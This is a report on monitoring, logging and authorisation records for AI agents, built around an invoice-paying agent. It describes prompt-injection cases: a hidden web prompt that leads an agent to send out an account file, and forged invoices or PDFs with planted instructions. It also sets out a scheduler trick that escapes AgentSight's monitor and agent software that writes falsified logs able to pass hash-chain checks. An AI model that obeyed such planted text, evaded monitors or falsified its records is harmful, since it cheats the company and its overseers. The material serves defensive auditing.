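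*Overeager Coding Agents* (2026), a study of agents that go beyond their instructions, records actions through two separate channels and compares snapshots of the file system from before and after each run. The snapshots show that a file changed, whichever program changed it, but not that a program read a file, or created one and deleted it before the second snapshot.

### How AgentSight works

Zheng and colleagues built AgentSight to connect the output of an agent's model with what the machine then did. It needs no changes to the agent's code.

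1. AgentSight attaches probes to the functions that an encryption library, such as OpenSSL, uses to send and receive data. The probes copy the agent's messages to the model just before encryption and the replies just after decryption.
2. It reassembles the replies, which often arrive in fragments.
3. Other probes, in the kernel, record when a program starts, opens a file or makes a connection.
4. A filter in the kernel discards events unless they come from the agent or from a program that the agent started, directly or through other programs.
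5. AgentSight links the remaining events to a model reply using three clues: which program started which, whether the event came within a window of 100 to 500 milliseconds after the reply, and whether a filename, address or command from the reply also appears in the event.
6. It sends the joined trace to a second language model, which looks for suspicious behaviour and returns an explanation with a confidence score.

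In the script example, the model's reply would contain the name convert.py, which matches the first event. The other events can be linked to that reply because the agent started Python and Python started curl.

To measure the slowdown, Zheng and colleagues ran Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, on three tasks, three times each with AgentSight and three times without. With AgentSight, Claude Code took 3.4% longer to study a code repository, 4.9% longer to write code and 0.4% longer to compile a program, for an average of 2.9%. Some of the difference could be chance, since there were only three runs and an agent takes different steps every time. But Bao, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *AgentLoupe*, tested AgentSight again on similar tasks with five runs each and found slowdowns of 4.5%, 2.5% and 1.7%, which also average 2.9%. The invoice agent would probably slow down less, because it spends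 most of its time waiting for the model and for remote tools.

Zheng and colleagues also describe three case studies. In the first, they told an agent to download and build a program whose instructions led to a web page with a hidden prompt. The agent followed the prompt and sent the machine's file of user accounts to an outside server. AgentSight captured 521 events, merged them into 37 and gave the trace a high attack score. In the second, an agent kept calling a search tool with the same wrong arguments, and the second model identified the loop. In the third, they monitored six coding agents working together, which produced 3,153 events after merging, and found that the agents sometimes delayed each other by locking the same files.

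These cases show that the method can work, but not how often it does. Zheng and colleagues don't report how many attacks AgentSight misses or how many false alarms it raises on ordinary runs. If just 1% of the invoice company's runs set off a false alarm, its staff would have 200 to check every month.

AgentSight also has a weakness in steps 4 and 5, which Bao and colleagues illustrate with an attack through the system's scheduler. The agent writes a malicious script, schedules it to run every hour and exits. The filter discards the event when the script runs because the scheduler started it, not the agent. Even without the filter, a delay of an hour would fall far outside the half-second window.

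Bao and colleagues' own tool, AgentLoupe, labels every file the agent writes, and any program that later opens or runs the file gets the same label. In tests, they traced two attacks back to the original conversation with the model: this attack and one in which an agent left harmful instructions in a file for a later session. AgentLoupe slowed the three tasks they timed by 4.5% to 8.0%. They haven't measured how often labels spread to programs that weren't involved in an attack or fail to reach programs that were. They inferred from AgentSight's design that it would miss both attacks, and didn't run the two tools side by side.

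### Prompts, arguments and privacy

A company can record every action and still lack the details needed to investigate any of them. Nian and colleagues therefore use two measures. The action coverage rate is the share of relevant actions that appear in the record, and record fidelity is the share of required fields that someone can recover for each recorded action. Suppose an investigator needs the tool, time, supplier, account and amount for each payment. Default OpenTelemetry spans could cover every payment but include only the tool and time, giving 100% coverage and 40% fidelity.

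Microsoft recommends logging prompts, model responses, tool arguments and the permissions in force, under written rules that balance investigators' needs against privacy and retention limits. Privacy is a serious constraint because an invoice agent's messages contain names, bank details and sometimes medical or legal bills. Researchers whose work Rao and colleagues reviewed warn that removing names may not be enough, because timestamps and activity details can still identify a person. AgentSight increases the privacy risk because whoever runs it can read every prompt in plain text.

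*Securing and Auditing Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) recommends storing identifiers, labels and hashes, with pointers to the full content. A hash is a short fingerprint computed from a piece of data. If payment records hold a hash of the account number, an analyst can check whether two payments went to the same account without seeing the number. Account numbers are short enough for an attacker to uncover an ordinary hash by trying them all, so the company should use a keyed hash, which nobody can compute without a secret key. Pointers stop working when the original content is deleted, for example if an invoice record points to an email and the mail system deletes old mail after 90 days.

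*Securing and Auditing Long-Horizon LLM Agents* makes this recommendation partly because storing full content is expensive for agents with long runs or large streams of data. Cost matters less for the invoice agent, which produces only about 4 gigabytes a month if each of the five model calls in a run involves 40 kilobytes of text. The company's main reason to store less is privacy, which it can protect by restricting access and deleting full messages sooner than the payment fields.

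### Sampling and rare events

A company with much more data may keep only a random sample of its traces. At a 5% sampling rate, the chance of keeping any one bad run is 5%. If a month has ten bad runs, the chance of keeping at least one is

```
1 − 0.95^10 = 0.40, or 40%
```

so in about six months out of ten the sample would contain no bad runs at all. It would take 59 bad runs in a month to give a 95% chance of keeping one. Random sampling is fine for estimating something common, such as the average length of a run, but it will usually lose the single $15,500 payment that accounts for most of the month's losses.

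Waiting until a run has finished helps the company decide whether to keep it. A common rule is to keep every run that contains an error, but the forged invoice caused no errors, so under this rule the company would still drop that run 95% of the time. Keeping every run that changes bank details would preserve it. With 100 such runs a month, the company would keep all 100 and about 995 of the other 19,900. It should also store each run's chance of selection, because anyone who estimates a failure rate from the sample has to correct for the unequal chances.

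The company could also sample only the bulky content and keep a short record of every action. Exposure counts would then stay exact, and an investigator would have at least the short record to start from for any payment.

### How long to keep records and who can change them

Records have to last longer than it takes people to discover a loss. The supplier in the earlier example phones after a few weeks, but the company will find some errors only in the annual audit. If it deletes its traces after 30 days, it can confirm from the bank statement that a payment was wrong but can no longer find out how the error happened. A sensible policy might be to keep the payment fields until that year's accounts have closed, and the full messages for a few months.

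The records also need protection from the agent. An agent that can run scripts may be able to delete or rewrite any file its login can reach, including its own log. Nian and colleagues rank the protections in four levels: none, a log that accepts only new entries, a log in which each entry contains a hash of the previous one, and a log with digital signatures. In the third level, called a hash chain, changing an old entry breaks the link to every later one.

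A hash chain protects entries after the software has written them, but it doesn't ensure that they were accurate to begin with. Dai and colleagues demonstrated this by making a coding agent's software write false records. In 14 runs the software left out the model's reply, and in another 14 it added a sentence that the model never wrote. The hash chain passed verification in all 28 runs.

They also tested whether a careful reader could spot changes to a record. A panel of people noticed 37% of the altered records and wrongly flagged 10% of the clean ones, and a language model noticed 49% and wrongly flagged 5%. Comparing each record with the log kept outside the agent's software worked far better. In the strictest test, with the rules fixed in advance, it caught 64 of 66 alterations and flagged none of 84 clean records.

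None of the 16 agent frameworks that Dai and colleagues examined keeps a record that an outsider could check without trusting the framework. A language model made those judgments from the source code, and a second model from another company also found no such record. So a deployer can't assume the agent comes with this protection. The deployer can get most of the benefit by immediately sending each record to storage that accepts new entries but no changes, under a login the agent doesn't have. At least one record should come from something other than the agent's software, such as a gateway.

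### Logging duties under the EU AI Act

The European Union's AI Act requires logging for the systems it classifies as high-risk. In the Act, a "provider" is whoever develops the system, or has it developed, and puts it on the market or into service under its own name. A company that builds its own agent can therefore be both provider and deployer, even if it buys the model from someone else.

| Article | Who has the duty | What the duty is |
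|---|---|---|
| 12 | Provider, through the system's design | The system can automatically record events throughout its lifetime |
| 19 | Provider | Keep the logs under its control for at least six months |
| 26 | Deployer | Monitor the system, and keep the logs under its control for at least six months |

*Article 12* (artificialintelligenceact.eu) requires logs to cover events that help identify risks or substantial changes to the system, and events that providers and deployers need for monitoring. It lists specific fields only for remote biometric identification, such as the start and end of each use and the people who verified the result. Article 19 (artificialintelligenceact.eu) sets the same six-month minimum for keeping logs as *Article 26* (European Commission) sets for deployers. Other EU or national law, especially on personal data, can change that period, and financial institutions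 keep the logs as part of the records that financial law requires.

None of these duties applies yet. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) postponed them to 2 December 2027 for the uses listed in the Act's Annex III, and to 2 August 2028 for products under the safety laws in Annex I. A system in service before its date is exempt unless its design changes significantly after that date, but systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 even if their design does not change. Legal 500's *The EU AI Act After The Digital Omnibus* (2026) advises companies not to plan on another extension, because the new dates are fixed and don't depend on when technical standards appear.

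An agent that pays suppliers' invoices probably isn't high-risk, since Legal 500's summary of Annex III lists areas such as recruitment, creditworthiness, and life and health insurance. An agent that screened job applicants would much more clearly be high-risk. Even with a high-risk system, a company could meet the logging duties and still lack the evidence for an investigation. Zhao (2026), in *Auditable Claims about AI Agents*, points out that Article 12 requires records without specifying which ones would settle a particular claim, such as the claim that a person approved every payment.

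### Testing how much the telemetry captures

A company that says it logs every payment should be able to test that claim, but Zhao explains why it can't do so from the agent's log alone. If a person approved every email the agent sent in one month, and a second month was the same except that the agent also sent one unapproved email and left it out of its log, the two logs would be identical. Any check that uses only the log and confirms that it is complete for the first month will wrongly confirm the same for the second. Signing the log doesn't help, because the signature would be valid in both months. The company needs a record that the agent doesn't write and that would contain the extra email.

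For payments, the bank statement is such a record. It is better than the ledger because a script that contacts the bank directly may leave no ledger entry. For changes of bank details, the company can use the ledger's change log, as long as the agent has no rights to edit it.

The test starts with a list of every route by which the agent could pay, including the ones it isn't supposed to use. The company sends a known number of tiny payments along each route to an account of its own, with reference numbers chosen in advance, and then looks for them in the telemetry. The results might look like this:

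| Route | Payments sent | On the bank statement | In the telemetry |
|---|---|---|---|
| Payment server behind the gateway | 25 | 25 | 25 |
| Payment program on the agent's machine | 25 | 25 | 24 |
| Script that contacts the bank directly | 25 | 25 | 0 |
| Job that the agent schedules for the night | 25 | 25 | 0 |

The company now knows which routes fail to record some payments. It should report each route's result separately, because the overall share of 49% depends on how many test payments it sent along each one. Recording 25 out of 25 doesn't prove that coverage is complete, since a route that misses one payment in ten at random would still record all 25 about 7% of the time. But many gaps are all-or-nothing, such as a server with its tracing switched off, and a few test payments will reveal those. The company should repeat the test after every upgrade to the agent, the gateway or a tool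 server.

To learn how much activity the telemetry misses, the company compares a normal month's records with the bank statement, matching payments one by one. Suppose the statement shows 20,000 payments by the agent and 19,400 of them have a matching record. Coverage by count is 97%. If the month's payments total $60 million and the 600 missing ones total $9 million, coverage by value is only 85%. A loss model needs both figures.

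Comparing totals instead of individual payments could hide the gap. If 1,500 of the recorded payments needed a second call for confirmation, the gateway would have counted 20,900 calls, which is more than the number of payments on the statement even though 600 payments are missing.

The matching has to run in both directions. If a payment on the statement has no record, the telemetry is incomplete. A record with no matching payment may reflect a refused payment, a harmless repeat or a false entry. Zhao gives a constructed example in which a mail gateway shows four emails from an agent's account but the agent's signed log shows only three. The agent may have sent the fourth outside its logged path, the log may have lost an entry, or a person may have used the same account. The company should give the agent its own logins to rule out the last explanation.

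Some actions leave no independent record to compare with the company's own. If the agent copies a paragraph of a confidential contract into a message to the model, neither the bank nor the ledger records this. The company can still send test cases through the routes it knows about, but it can't calculate what share of real cases it captures. It should say so, and not report the share it captures for payments as if it covered all actions.

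### Agents that nobody registered

The coverage figure also leaves out agents that the company doesn't know it has. A company that has registered 12 agents and receives complete telemetry from all of them would report 100% coverage. If staff have set up three more on their own, the true figure is 12 out of 15, or 80%, but the calculation doesn't reveal the error because the three are missing from the denominator too. The bank statement doesn't help much, because an agent that works through an employee's login looks like the employee there.

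Participants in Rao and colleagues' workshops said that employees with access to approved AI tools may still use personal accounts for some questions, and that companies often don't know who uses which systems, including on personal devices. Microsoft says that companies need to know how many agents are running, which they can't learn from the telemetry of the agents they already monitor.

A company can look for unregistered agents in its network logs, which show connections to model providers, and in expense claims for AI subscriptions. The overlap between the two lists gives a rough estimate of how many agents are on neither. Suppose there are 20 unregistered agents in the network logs and 10 in the expense claims, with 8 on both lists. The claims include 8 of the 20 agents in the logs, or 40%. If they include 40% of all unregistered agents, there are 10 ÷ 0.4 = 25 in total. The two lists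 contain 22 different agents, so about three are on neither.

This works only if being on one list doesn't affect an agent's chance of being on the other, which is doubtful here. An agent that an employee runs on a personal laptop and pays for personally will appear on neither list, so the real number is probably higher than 25. The company may see only the agent's results, such as an order or a changed customer record under the employee's name.

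## Linking actions to the person who authorised them

A company that has registered an agent and records everything it does may still not know whose authority the agent was using. Suppose the finance director has told the invoice agent to pay approved invoices of up to $10,000, with no end date. On Monday, Dana in procurement asked it to update the bank details of the company's packaging suppliers, who have new accounts, by Friday. Each of these grants of authority is a delegation. The director's covers only payments, and Dana's covers only the changes to bank details.

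On Wednesday the agent changes a packaging supplier's bank details and pays $4,180 into the new account. The ledger entry is the same whether the agent made the change under Dana's delegation or while handling the invoice for the director. In the first case, the agent stayed within its authority, and the company should ask why Dana thought the supplier had changed banks. In the second, it exceeded its authority and could do the same with any of the month's 20,000 invoices.

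### Same trace, different authority

Actions can be grouped into traces, by the request that caused them, or into delegations, by the permission that covers them. The director's delegation covers about 20,000 traces a month, while the trace of Wednesday's run may contain actions under both delegations. The table lists six actions the agent took that day, all under one login, and shows two ways of assigning them.

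| Trace | Action | If the change was part of Dana's job | If the agent made it while working for the director |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Read the packaging supplier's invoice | Director | Director |
| 1 | Look up the supplier | Director | Director |
| 1 | Change the supplier's bank account | Dana | Director |
| 1 | Pay $4,180 | Director | Director |
| 2 | Look up a second packaging supplier | Dana | Dana |
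| 2 | Change the second supplier's bank account | Dana | Dana |

The times, tools, login and trace IDs fit both columns. An analyst who assumed one delegation per trace would choose the right-hand column and conclude, perhaps wrongly, that the agent had broken its limits.

Mishra and Sharad give a counterexample of the same kind in *Observability for Delegated Execution in Agentic AI Systems*, published in June 2026. Six events on Drive, Slack and Confluence fit two different assignments of authority equally well. In another example, an agent reads two documents, searches a Slack channel, posts a draft there and writes a report, and each of the five actions has its own trace. Grouping the actions by time gives one task, grouping by tool gives two, and grouping by trace gives five.

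They also prove a general result. In slightly simplified notation, they treat logging as a function that takes in everything that happened and returns only part of it:

```
F(E, C, A, D, R) = (E, C, A)

E   the events
C   the causal links between events, such as the tree in a trace
A   the attributes of each event, such as time, tool, login and outcome
D   the delegations
R   which events belong to which delegation
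```

The records don't include R, so two different versions of R can leave identical records, and no analysis of those records alone can recover the true one. In statistical terms, R is non-identifiable. For example, if six events are divided between two delegations and each delegation covers at least one event, 2^6 − 2 = 62 versions of R would leave the same records.

The proof's one condition is that no attribute in A encodes the delegation. If the agent used one login for the director's work and another for Dana's, the ledger would show which delegation the change came under. The condition makes the result close to true by definition, so the result's practical importance depends on how often real logs lack such an attribute. Analysts can also use other facts to rule out some assignments. For example, nothing the agent did last week can belong to a delegation Dana made on Monday.

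Many companies seem to lack such an attribute. A draft submitted in August to the IETF (2026), the body that develops internet standards, gives one reason. The person who creates an agent usually can't issue logins for the systems it will use, so in practice all the agents of an installation share one. In Cloud Security Alliance's *More Than Two-Thirds of Organizations Cannot Clearly Distinguish AI Agent from Human* (2026), a survey of 228 IT and security professionals, 43% said their organisations used shared service accounts for agents, and 31% said agents could work under human users' identities. In another survey, reported in Cloud Security Alliance's *The Visibility Gap in Autonomous AI Agents* (2026), only 28% could reliably trace agents' actions to a human or system in all their environments. Vendors of identity software commissioned both surveys and benefit from alarming answers,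 but respondents can at least look up whether their agents use shared accounts.

Session and task identifiers don't solve the problem, because they also identify the work rather than the permission behind it. The director's delegation outlasts any session by months. If the agent retries a failed job in a new session or hands part of it to another agent, the work done under one delegation is split across several sessions with nothing to connect them. A single session can also contain work for both the director and Dana.

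### Recording the delegation when the agent acts

Since nobody can reliably work out the delegation afterwards, Mishra and Sharad propose recording it at the time of each call. They define a common information model, a fixed set of fields that a gateway fills in for every action. The model has to meet four requirements:

| Requirement | What goes wrong without it | What the gateway does |
|---|---|---|
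| An identifier always refers to the same grant | Reused identifiers mix two people's work | Creates a new identifier for each delegation and stores who made it and when |
| Delegations are independent of traces | Retries and background jobs drop out of the group | Keeps the delegation and trace identifiers in separate fields |
| Delegations to other agents stay linked to the original | Nobody can add up everything done under the original grant | Records the parent delegation's identifier |
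| Actions have the same names in every system | Analysts need separate rules for each tool | Translates each tool's operations into common verbs, such as read, write and share |

Records that have to serve as evidence need a further protection. The gateway must get each delegation's identity from an authenticated login, and can't simply accept whatever identifier an agent sends. With only the seven required fields, the change of bank details would look like this:

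```
{
  "time": "2026-10-14T10:42:05Z",
  "event_id": "e-5521",
  "delegation_id": "del-7b3a",
  "principal": { "user_id": "dana" },
  "agent": { "agent_id": "invoice-agent" },
  "tool": { "name": "supplier-records" },
  "action": { "semantic": "write" }
}
```

An analyst can now find everything the agent did for Dana by filtering on one field. To include work that the agent passed to other agents, the analyst also follows the parent identifiers. If a call arrives without a delegation, the gateway records its authoriser as unknown, so the company can measure the share of its agent's actions that nobody has clearly authorised.

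The required fields leave out the supplier, the account and the amount, so they are not enough for estimating losses. The list of verbs suits documents and chat better than money, since it has no word for a payment. One programmer might record a payment as "write" and another as "invoke", so the company should add its own verb, which the model permits.

The gateway also has to distinguish Dana's job from the director's. The simplest way is for the company to start a separate copy of the agent, with its own credentials, for each delegation. If one copy handles both jobs, the agent has to choose which delegation's identifier to use for each call, and the gateway can check only that the delegation exists and allows the action. That check would still be useful in the Wednesday example, because only Dana's delegation allows changes to bank details, but it wouldn't help if both delegations allowed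 them.

### What the tests measured and what the gateway costs

Mishra and Sharad tested how well existing methods group events by delegation when the records don't show which delegation each event belongs to. They simulated a company with 10,000 users and 100,000 agents and ran each of three kinds of task 3,000 times. Between 60% and 80% of the events had a trace ID. The first method grouped events by trace ID, or by session or task ID when there was no trace ID. The second grouped them by time, using windows of five seconds to two minutes. The third combined traces and sessions with time, user, agent and tool. Each cell in the table below gives the median share of a delegation's events that the method found, followed by the median number of groupings that fitted the records.

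| Task | Trace | Time window | Combined |
|---|---|---|---|
| Parallel reads in several tools | 6%; 1 | 100%; 169 | 100%; 1,543 |
| Agents that start other agents | 100%; 1 | 100%; 10,856 | 100%; 107,718 |
| Repeated attempts after failures | 4%; 1 | 100%; 130 | 100%; 1,107 |

Sorting by trace missed most events in two of the tasks because each delegation was broken into unconnected pieces, with a median of 35 for the parallel reads and 55 for the repeated attempts. The other methods found all the events in the median case, but this measure doesn't penalise a method for including events from somebody else's delegation. The other methods' high numbers of possible groupings suggest that they didn't separate delegations well. The discussion of these results attributes the 10,856 to sorting by trace, but the results table lists it under time windows, as above.

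Sorting by trace did well when agents started other agents, even though this might seem the hardest case, because each delegation in this simulation produced a single connected trace. Mishra and Sharad call that a coincidence of the set-up, but it also suggests that a company that passes trace context between all its agents would have less trouble linking actions to the person who authorised them.

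Mishra and Sharad's own system recovered every delegation correctly, but it was certain to, because the gateway's records also supplied the correct answers for the test. The result covers only actions that pass through the gateway, which were 80% of tool calls in the simulation. They also chose settings that would make the existing methods fail, so the figures don't show how often a real company would lose track of who authorised an action. The invoice company would probably have far fewer doubtful cases, because nearly everything its agent does falls under the director's delegation. The main exceptions are the 100 changes of bank details a month.

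The gateway adds little storage or delay. In a smaller test with real tool calls, a record grew from 341 to 588 bytes. For the invoice agent's 80,000 tool calls a month, the extra 247 bytes per call come to about 20 megabytes. The median added delay was 0.01 milliseconds per call, and 95% of calls took at most 0.29 milliseconds longer. Mishra and Sharad expect both storage and delay to increase at production scale. They don't estimate the staff time needed to route every tool through the gateway and update the translations when tools change. That time could easily cost more than the storage.

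They do estimate the work saved in investigations. By their count, answering a typical question about delegations takes 5 to 14 steps with ordinary logs and 1 to 3 with their model. A step might be joining two tools' records or matching user names. They counted steps in queries and didn't time any analysts. Both work at Splunk, part of Cisco, which sells log analysis and a monitoring product for agents. Their employer's interest doesn't affect the proof, but it is a reason to test the savings independently.

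Calls that bypass the gateway, such as a payment made through run_script, would leave no delegation record, and anyone who took over the gateway could falsify the records. An employee could also hide a large task by splitting it across delegations. In one of Mishra and Sharad's examples, an employee makes ten delegations that each read one sensitive document and an eleventh that shares them. No single delegation looks alarming, but the gateway links all 11 to the employee, so a search by person would find them.

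### Putting the identifier in trace metadata

Instead of adopting a new model, a company could add a delegation identifier to the metadata that already travels with each trace. *Observability in Agentic Networking*, from Kubernetes, proposes something similar for its widely used system for running software across many machines. Programs would use baggage, a set of labelled values that accompanies trace context, to pass along the ID of the user who delegated authority and the ID of the agent.

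This would separate the director's work from Dana's if the software attaches the right user to each call. It fails when one person gives the same agent two jobs. Suppose Dana also asked the agent on Tuesday to correct suppliers' postal addresses. Calls for both jobs would carry the same two IDs, so if the agent changed a bank account during the address job, the metadata wouldn't show that it had gone beyond that request. The proposal also gives retries a common trace ID, which connects repeated attempts but doesn't identify the authorisation behind them.

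Adding a delegation ID as a third value would fix this case, but it would not control who sets that value. OpenTelemetry's *Baggage* warns that there are no built-in checks on where baggage came from, so an agent that follows instructions hidden in a PDF could attach the director's delegation ID to its calls. This matters more because, under the Kubernetes proposal, programs would use baggage to decide access as well as to keep records.

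Programs don't copy baggage into spans unless a developer configures them to, so the identifier could travel with every call and never reach the company's records. Automatic instrumentation sends baggage with most network requests, including those to outside companies, so the identifier should be a random string rather than a readable label such as "Dana, new bank accounts".

The simple approach works for a company that runs all the components, has rules for retries and for work passed to other agents, and can trust its agents not to alter the values. Such a company would in effect have built the common information model inside OpenTelemetry, which Mishra and Sharad explicitly allow. The invoice agent reads PDFs from strangers, so its gateway should set the delegation ID and overwrite any value the agent sends.

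Kubernetes also proposes a span that records the rule that allowed or blocked each call. An auditor could use it to see that company policy permitted a change of bank details, but would still need the delegation to learn who had asked for the change.

### When one agent passes work to another

Linking an action to a person gets harder when several agents share the work. *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* (2026) warns that information can be lost at each handover. If the invoice agent hands payments to a separate payment agent, that agent may get only part of the original request, and may call a tool with a credential that identifies the software it runs on but not the user.

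MCP handles access through OAuth, a standard under which a login service issues tokens that let a program act with stated rights. Jones et al. (2020), in *OAuth 2.0 Token Exchange*, describe how a program can swap one token for another when it calls the next service. They distinguish impersonation from delegation. Under impersonation, the payment agent receives a token that makes it indistinguishable from the director, so the payment server has no sign that an agent was involved. Under delegation, the token names both:

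```
{
  "sub": "finance-director",
  "act": {
    "sub": "payment-agent",
    "act": { "sub": "invoice-agent" }
  }
}
```

The outer "act" field names the agent acting now, the payment agent, and the "act" field inside it names the agent that passed on the work, the invoice agent. When a server decides whether to allow a call, it may consider the director and the payment agent. It must not consider the invoice agent, which is named only for information.

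The token shows who took part but not which of the director's requests led to the payment. *Cryptographically Verifiable Actor Chains for OAuth 2.0 Token Exchange* (Prasad, Krishnan and colleagues, 2026) proposes an identifier that the login service creates at the start of a workflow and keeps through every later exchange. In the stricter versions of the design, each agent also signs its step, so that an auditor can later check that it took part. But the identifier lasts for only one workflow. If every invoice starts a workflow, the director's single delegation would have 20,000 identifiers a month, and the company would still have to record that they all came from that delegation. The design is an early draft that expires on 17 December 2026 unless renewed.

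Recording the chain of delegation doesn't limit what the agents in it can do. *Bounded Agents* (2026) points out that authority should narrow at each step, and that token exchange has no mechanism to calculate and enforce the reduction. The payment agent needs permission to pay one invoice, but might receive the invoice agent's full right to pay anything up to $10,000.

*AIP* (2026) proposes a token for MCP and A2A that carries both the narrower permissions and the history. Each handover adds 340 to 380 bytes, and checking a compact token took less than 0.2 milliseconds in tests. The system rejected all 600 attacks that its developers tried, though outside attackers might think of others. A month later, *AI Identity* (2026) concluded that no protocol could yet prove which person had authorised an action at the third or fourth handover, and that the techniques for doing so were not ready for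 production.

### Plans for agent identity in MCP

MCP's present rules assume that a person approves access in a browser. As well as letting agents act for absent users, Model Context Protocol's August 2026 roadmap aims to give them their own identities and let them pass narrower authority to sub-agents, the helpers that an agent starts for part of a task. The maintainers plan to use token exchange and three other existing or developing mechanisms:

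- Demonstrating Proof of Possession ties a token to a secret key, so that a thief who copies only the token can't use it.
- Workload Identity Federation lets a tool server accept an identity vouched for by the platform where the agent runs, in place of a long-lived key that somebody pasted into a settings file.
- The Identity Assertion JWT Authorization Grant, or ID-JAG, lets a company's login system vouch for a user to another service.

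These mechanisms should give tool servers better evidence of which agent is calling and for whom, and would make shared logins easier to avoid. The published plan doesn't include an identifier for the delegation itself, so a company would still have to add one to distinguish Dana's two jobs. Model Context Protocol (2026) reported on 16 November that the working group on agent identity was still forming, and described the roadmap as current thinking, not a firm commitment.

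Other standards bodies are also at an early stage. In a NIST concept paper, *Accelerating the Adoption of Software and AI Agent Identity and Authorization*, Booth, Fisher and colleagues (2026) asked the public how to tie an agent's actions back to a human's authorisation. The resulting project at NIST's cybersecurity centre has a page, NCCoE's *Software and SI Agent Identity and Authorization*, with a summary of the replies but no draft project description yet. An IETF working group has adopted a draft on login practices, *AI Agent Authentication and Authorization*. *An Architecture for Auditing AI Agent Delegation and Interactions* (Kuehlewind and Birkholz, 2026) goes further towards what an investigator needs, with a design that links a user's intent, the delegation, the authorisation and the action. It is a first draft, and a company that needs these links now will have to build them itself.

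### Authorised, but not necessarily intended

Suppose the invoice company has done so, and its gateway shows that the agent changed the packaging supplier's account number under Dana's delegation. Dana may have given the agent the new number, the agent may have confused two suppliers with similar names, or the forged invoice may have contained hidden instructions to use the thief's account. The gateway's record would be the same in all three cases, because it links a call to the delegation in force and not to what prompted the call.

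Mishra and Sharad acknowledge this limit and suggest watching for agents whose activities expand without a new grant. In their example, a user asks for a summary of fourth-quarter sales. The agent reads the sales figures and searches customer records, but then opens a table of employees' pay and shares a detailed breakdown in a broad Slack channel. Software could flag the last two steps from the delegation records alone, without anyone reading the agent's messages. A person would then have to find out whether the agent had a good reason, made a mistake or followed an attacker's instructions.

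The same software would flag a change of bank details under the director's delegation, because work under that delegation doesn't normally involve such changes. It probably wouldn't flag one under Dana's delegation, because Dana asked for packaging suppliers' bank details to be changed. The text the model wrote before its answer might suggest why it chose that account, but the company would still have to compare the account with Dana's list and phone the supplier.

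## Agent behaviour on systems the company does not control

When the company phones the packaging supplier, it is asking for a fact from records it can't collect. Agents often leave part of the evidence about their work in other organisations' records. The table lists four common situations and, for each, something both sides could store so they can match their records later.

| Situation | What the company sees | What the other party sees | What would join the records |
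|---|---|---|---|
| Agent inside purchased software | Changes to its own data, and any activity log the vendor offers | Instructions, model calls and tool calls | The vendor's run ID, stored with each change |
| Another company's agent | Its own request, the task's status and the answer | How the agent arrived at the answer | A task ID or trace ID that both sides keep |
| Tool that calls further tools | Arguments, result and time taken | The further calls | A trace ID that every service passes on |
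| Agent that uses a browser or desktop | Clicks, typed text and screenshots | Web requests and submitted forms | A confirmation number, or a signed identifier on each request |

### Agents inside purchased software

Suppose the company replaces its invoice agent with one built into its accounting software. The vendor writes the instructions, chooses the model and runs the tools. The company can still see each change in its ledger, but the model calls and tool calls run on the vendor's machines, under the vendor's account with the model provider. The company needs the vendor's trace to find out why the agent changed a supplier's bank details. The vendor can find the right trace quickly if each ledger entry includes the ID of the run that made it.

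One participant in Rao and colleagues' workshops complained of being unable to see what outside applications would do with an organisation's data. Participants also struggled to keep up with vendors' rapid releases and to set up monitoring for new AI features before they went live. A company could therefore acquire an agent through a routine software update, and its list of agents would be out of date even if no employee had broken a rule.

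The company also can't record the model and version as it could for its own agent, so it may not know when the vendor switches models. The vendor could add a version number to each ledger entry, which would reveal very little about how its product works.

### A supplier's own agent

The packaging supplier may have an agent too. Under Agent2Agent (A2A), a protocol for messages between agents, an agent's owner publishes an agent card listing what the agent can do. Google's *Announcing the Agent2Agent Protocol (A2A)* describes how another agent can then send that agent a task, follow the task's status and receive the output, called an artifact.

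Suppose the invoice agent uses A2A to ask the supplier's billing agent about the new bank account, so that nobody has to phone. The company's record of the check could match either of two records at the supplier:

```
Company's record

10:41:52   SendMessage   check account ending 7713, invoice attached
10:41:53   task t-904    TASK_STATE_WORKING
10:41:58   task t-904    TASK_STATE_COMPLETED    account confirmed

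Supplier's record, version A

10:41:53   task t-904    received
10:41:55   look up 7713 in the supplier's list of its own accounts
10:41:58   task t-904    account confirmed

Supplier's record, version B

10:41:53   task t-904    received
10:41:55   read account number from the attached invoice
10:41:58   task t-904    account confirmed
```

In version B, the billing agent compares the forged invoice with itself. The company gets the same answer as in version A, pays the thief and keeps a record that seems to prove it checked the invoice. Phoning someone in the supplier's finance department would have provided better evidence, because that person would probably have looked at the supplier's own accounts.

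The A2A protocol's specification makes "opaque execution" a guiding principle, under which agents work together without sharing their internal thoughts, plans or tool implementations. This is reasonable between businesses, since a supplier wouldn't want customers to read its agent's instructions or see which other customers' records it opened. But the company receives the supplier's answer without the evidence for it.

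The company can at least count the tasks it sends and see how they end. The Agentic AI Foundation's account of the A2A 1.0 protocol lists task states such as submitted, working and completed, and the new version adds states for tasks that the remote agent rejects or that need authorisation. Version 1.0 also renamed the protocol's methods, for example from message/send to SendMessage, so a gateway that counts only the new names will miss traffic from older software. The company can observe little between tasks when somebody else runs the agent. *Workstream* (Bhati, 2026) describes a developer dashboard that fetches the outside agent's card and checks whether the agent is available.

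Trace context could connect the two companies' records. A2A's guidance for businesses recommends that both sides take part in distributed tracing and pass trace IDs in standard HTTP headers. According to the monitoring vendor Openlayer, A2A's software libraries can do this automatically. But the guidance doesn't require it, and the six IBM agents described earlier didn't do it even within a single product.

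A shared trace ID also doesn't give either company the other's spans. In an A2A extension published by the vendor Aion, trace context travels only from the caller to the remote agent. The remote agent shouldn't send trace data back, and engineers are meant to join the records in a shared logging system. Two departments can easily share such a system, but two companies normally don't. Between companies, a trace ID works more like a reference number that the company can quote to the supplier, which can find the run if it kept the trace and is willing to look.

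The company may also have reached the wrong agent. If the invoice agent took the other agent's address from the forged invoice, it could be asking the thief's agent to confirm the thief's account. A2A 1.0 supports signed agent cards, but a thief can sign one too, so a signature helps only if the company already knows which key belongs to the supplier. Lin (2026) warns in *A2A Protocol 1.0 at the Gateway* that companies still have to select which cards to trust, check credentials and restrict which remote agents their own agents can reach. The company should take the agent's address, like the phone number, from its existing supplier file and not from the invoice.

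### Tools that call further tools

Suppose the outside service that reads invoices sends each PDF to a second company for text recognition, then looks up the supplier in a commercial register run by a third. The company using the service sees one call that took 1.6 seconds and returned a name, an amount and an account number. The service's operator also sees the two calls it makes to its subcontractors, and each subcontractor sees only the call it receives.

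If the result contains $41,800 where the PDF has $4,180, the company can find the error by checking the PDF, but it can't tell from its own records whether the text-recognition service misread the number or the invoice reader garbled it afterwards. The company may also not know that the text-recognition service has a copy of every invoice, including its bank details and any personal data.

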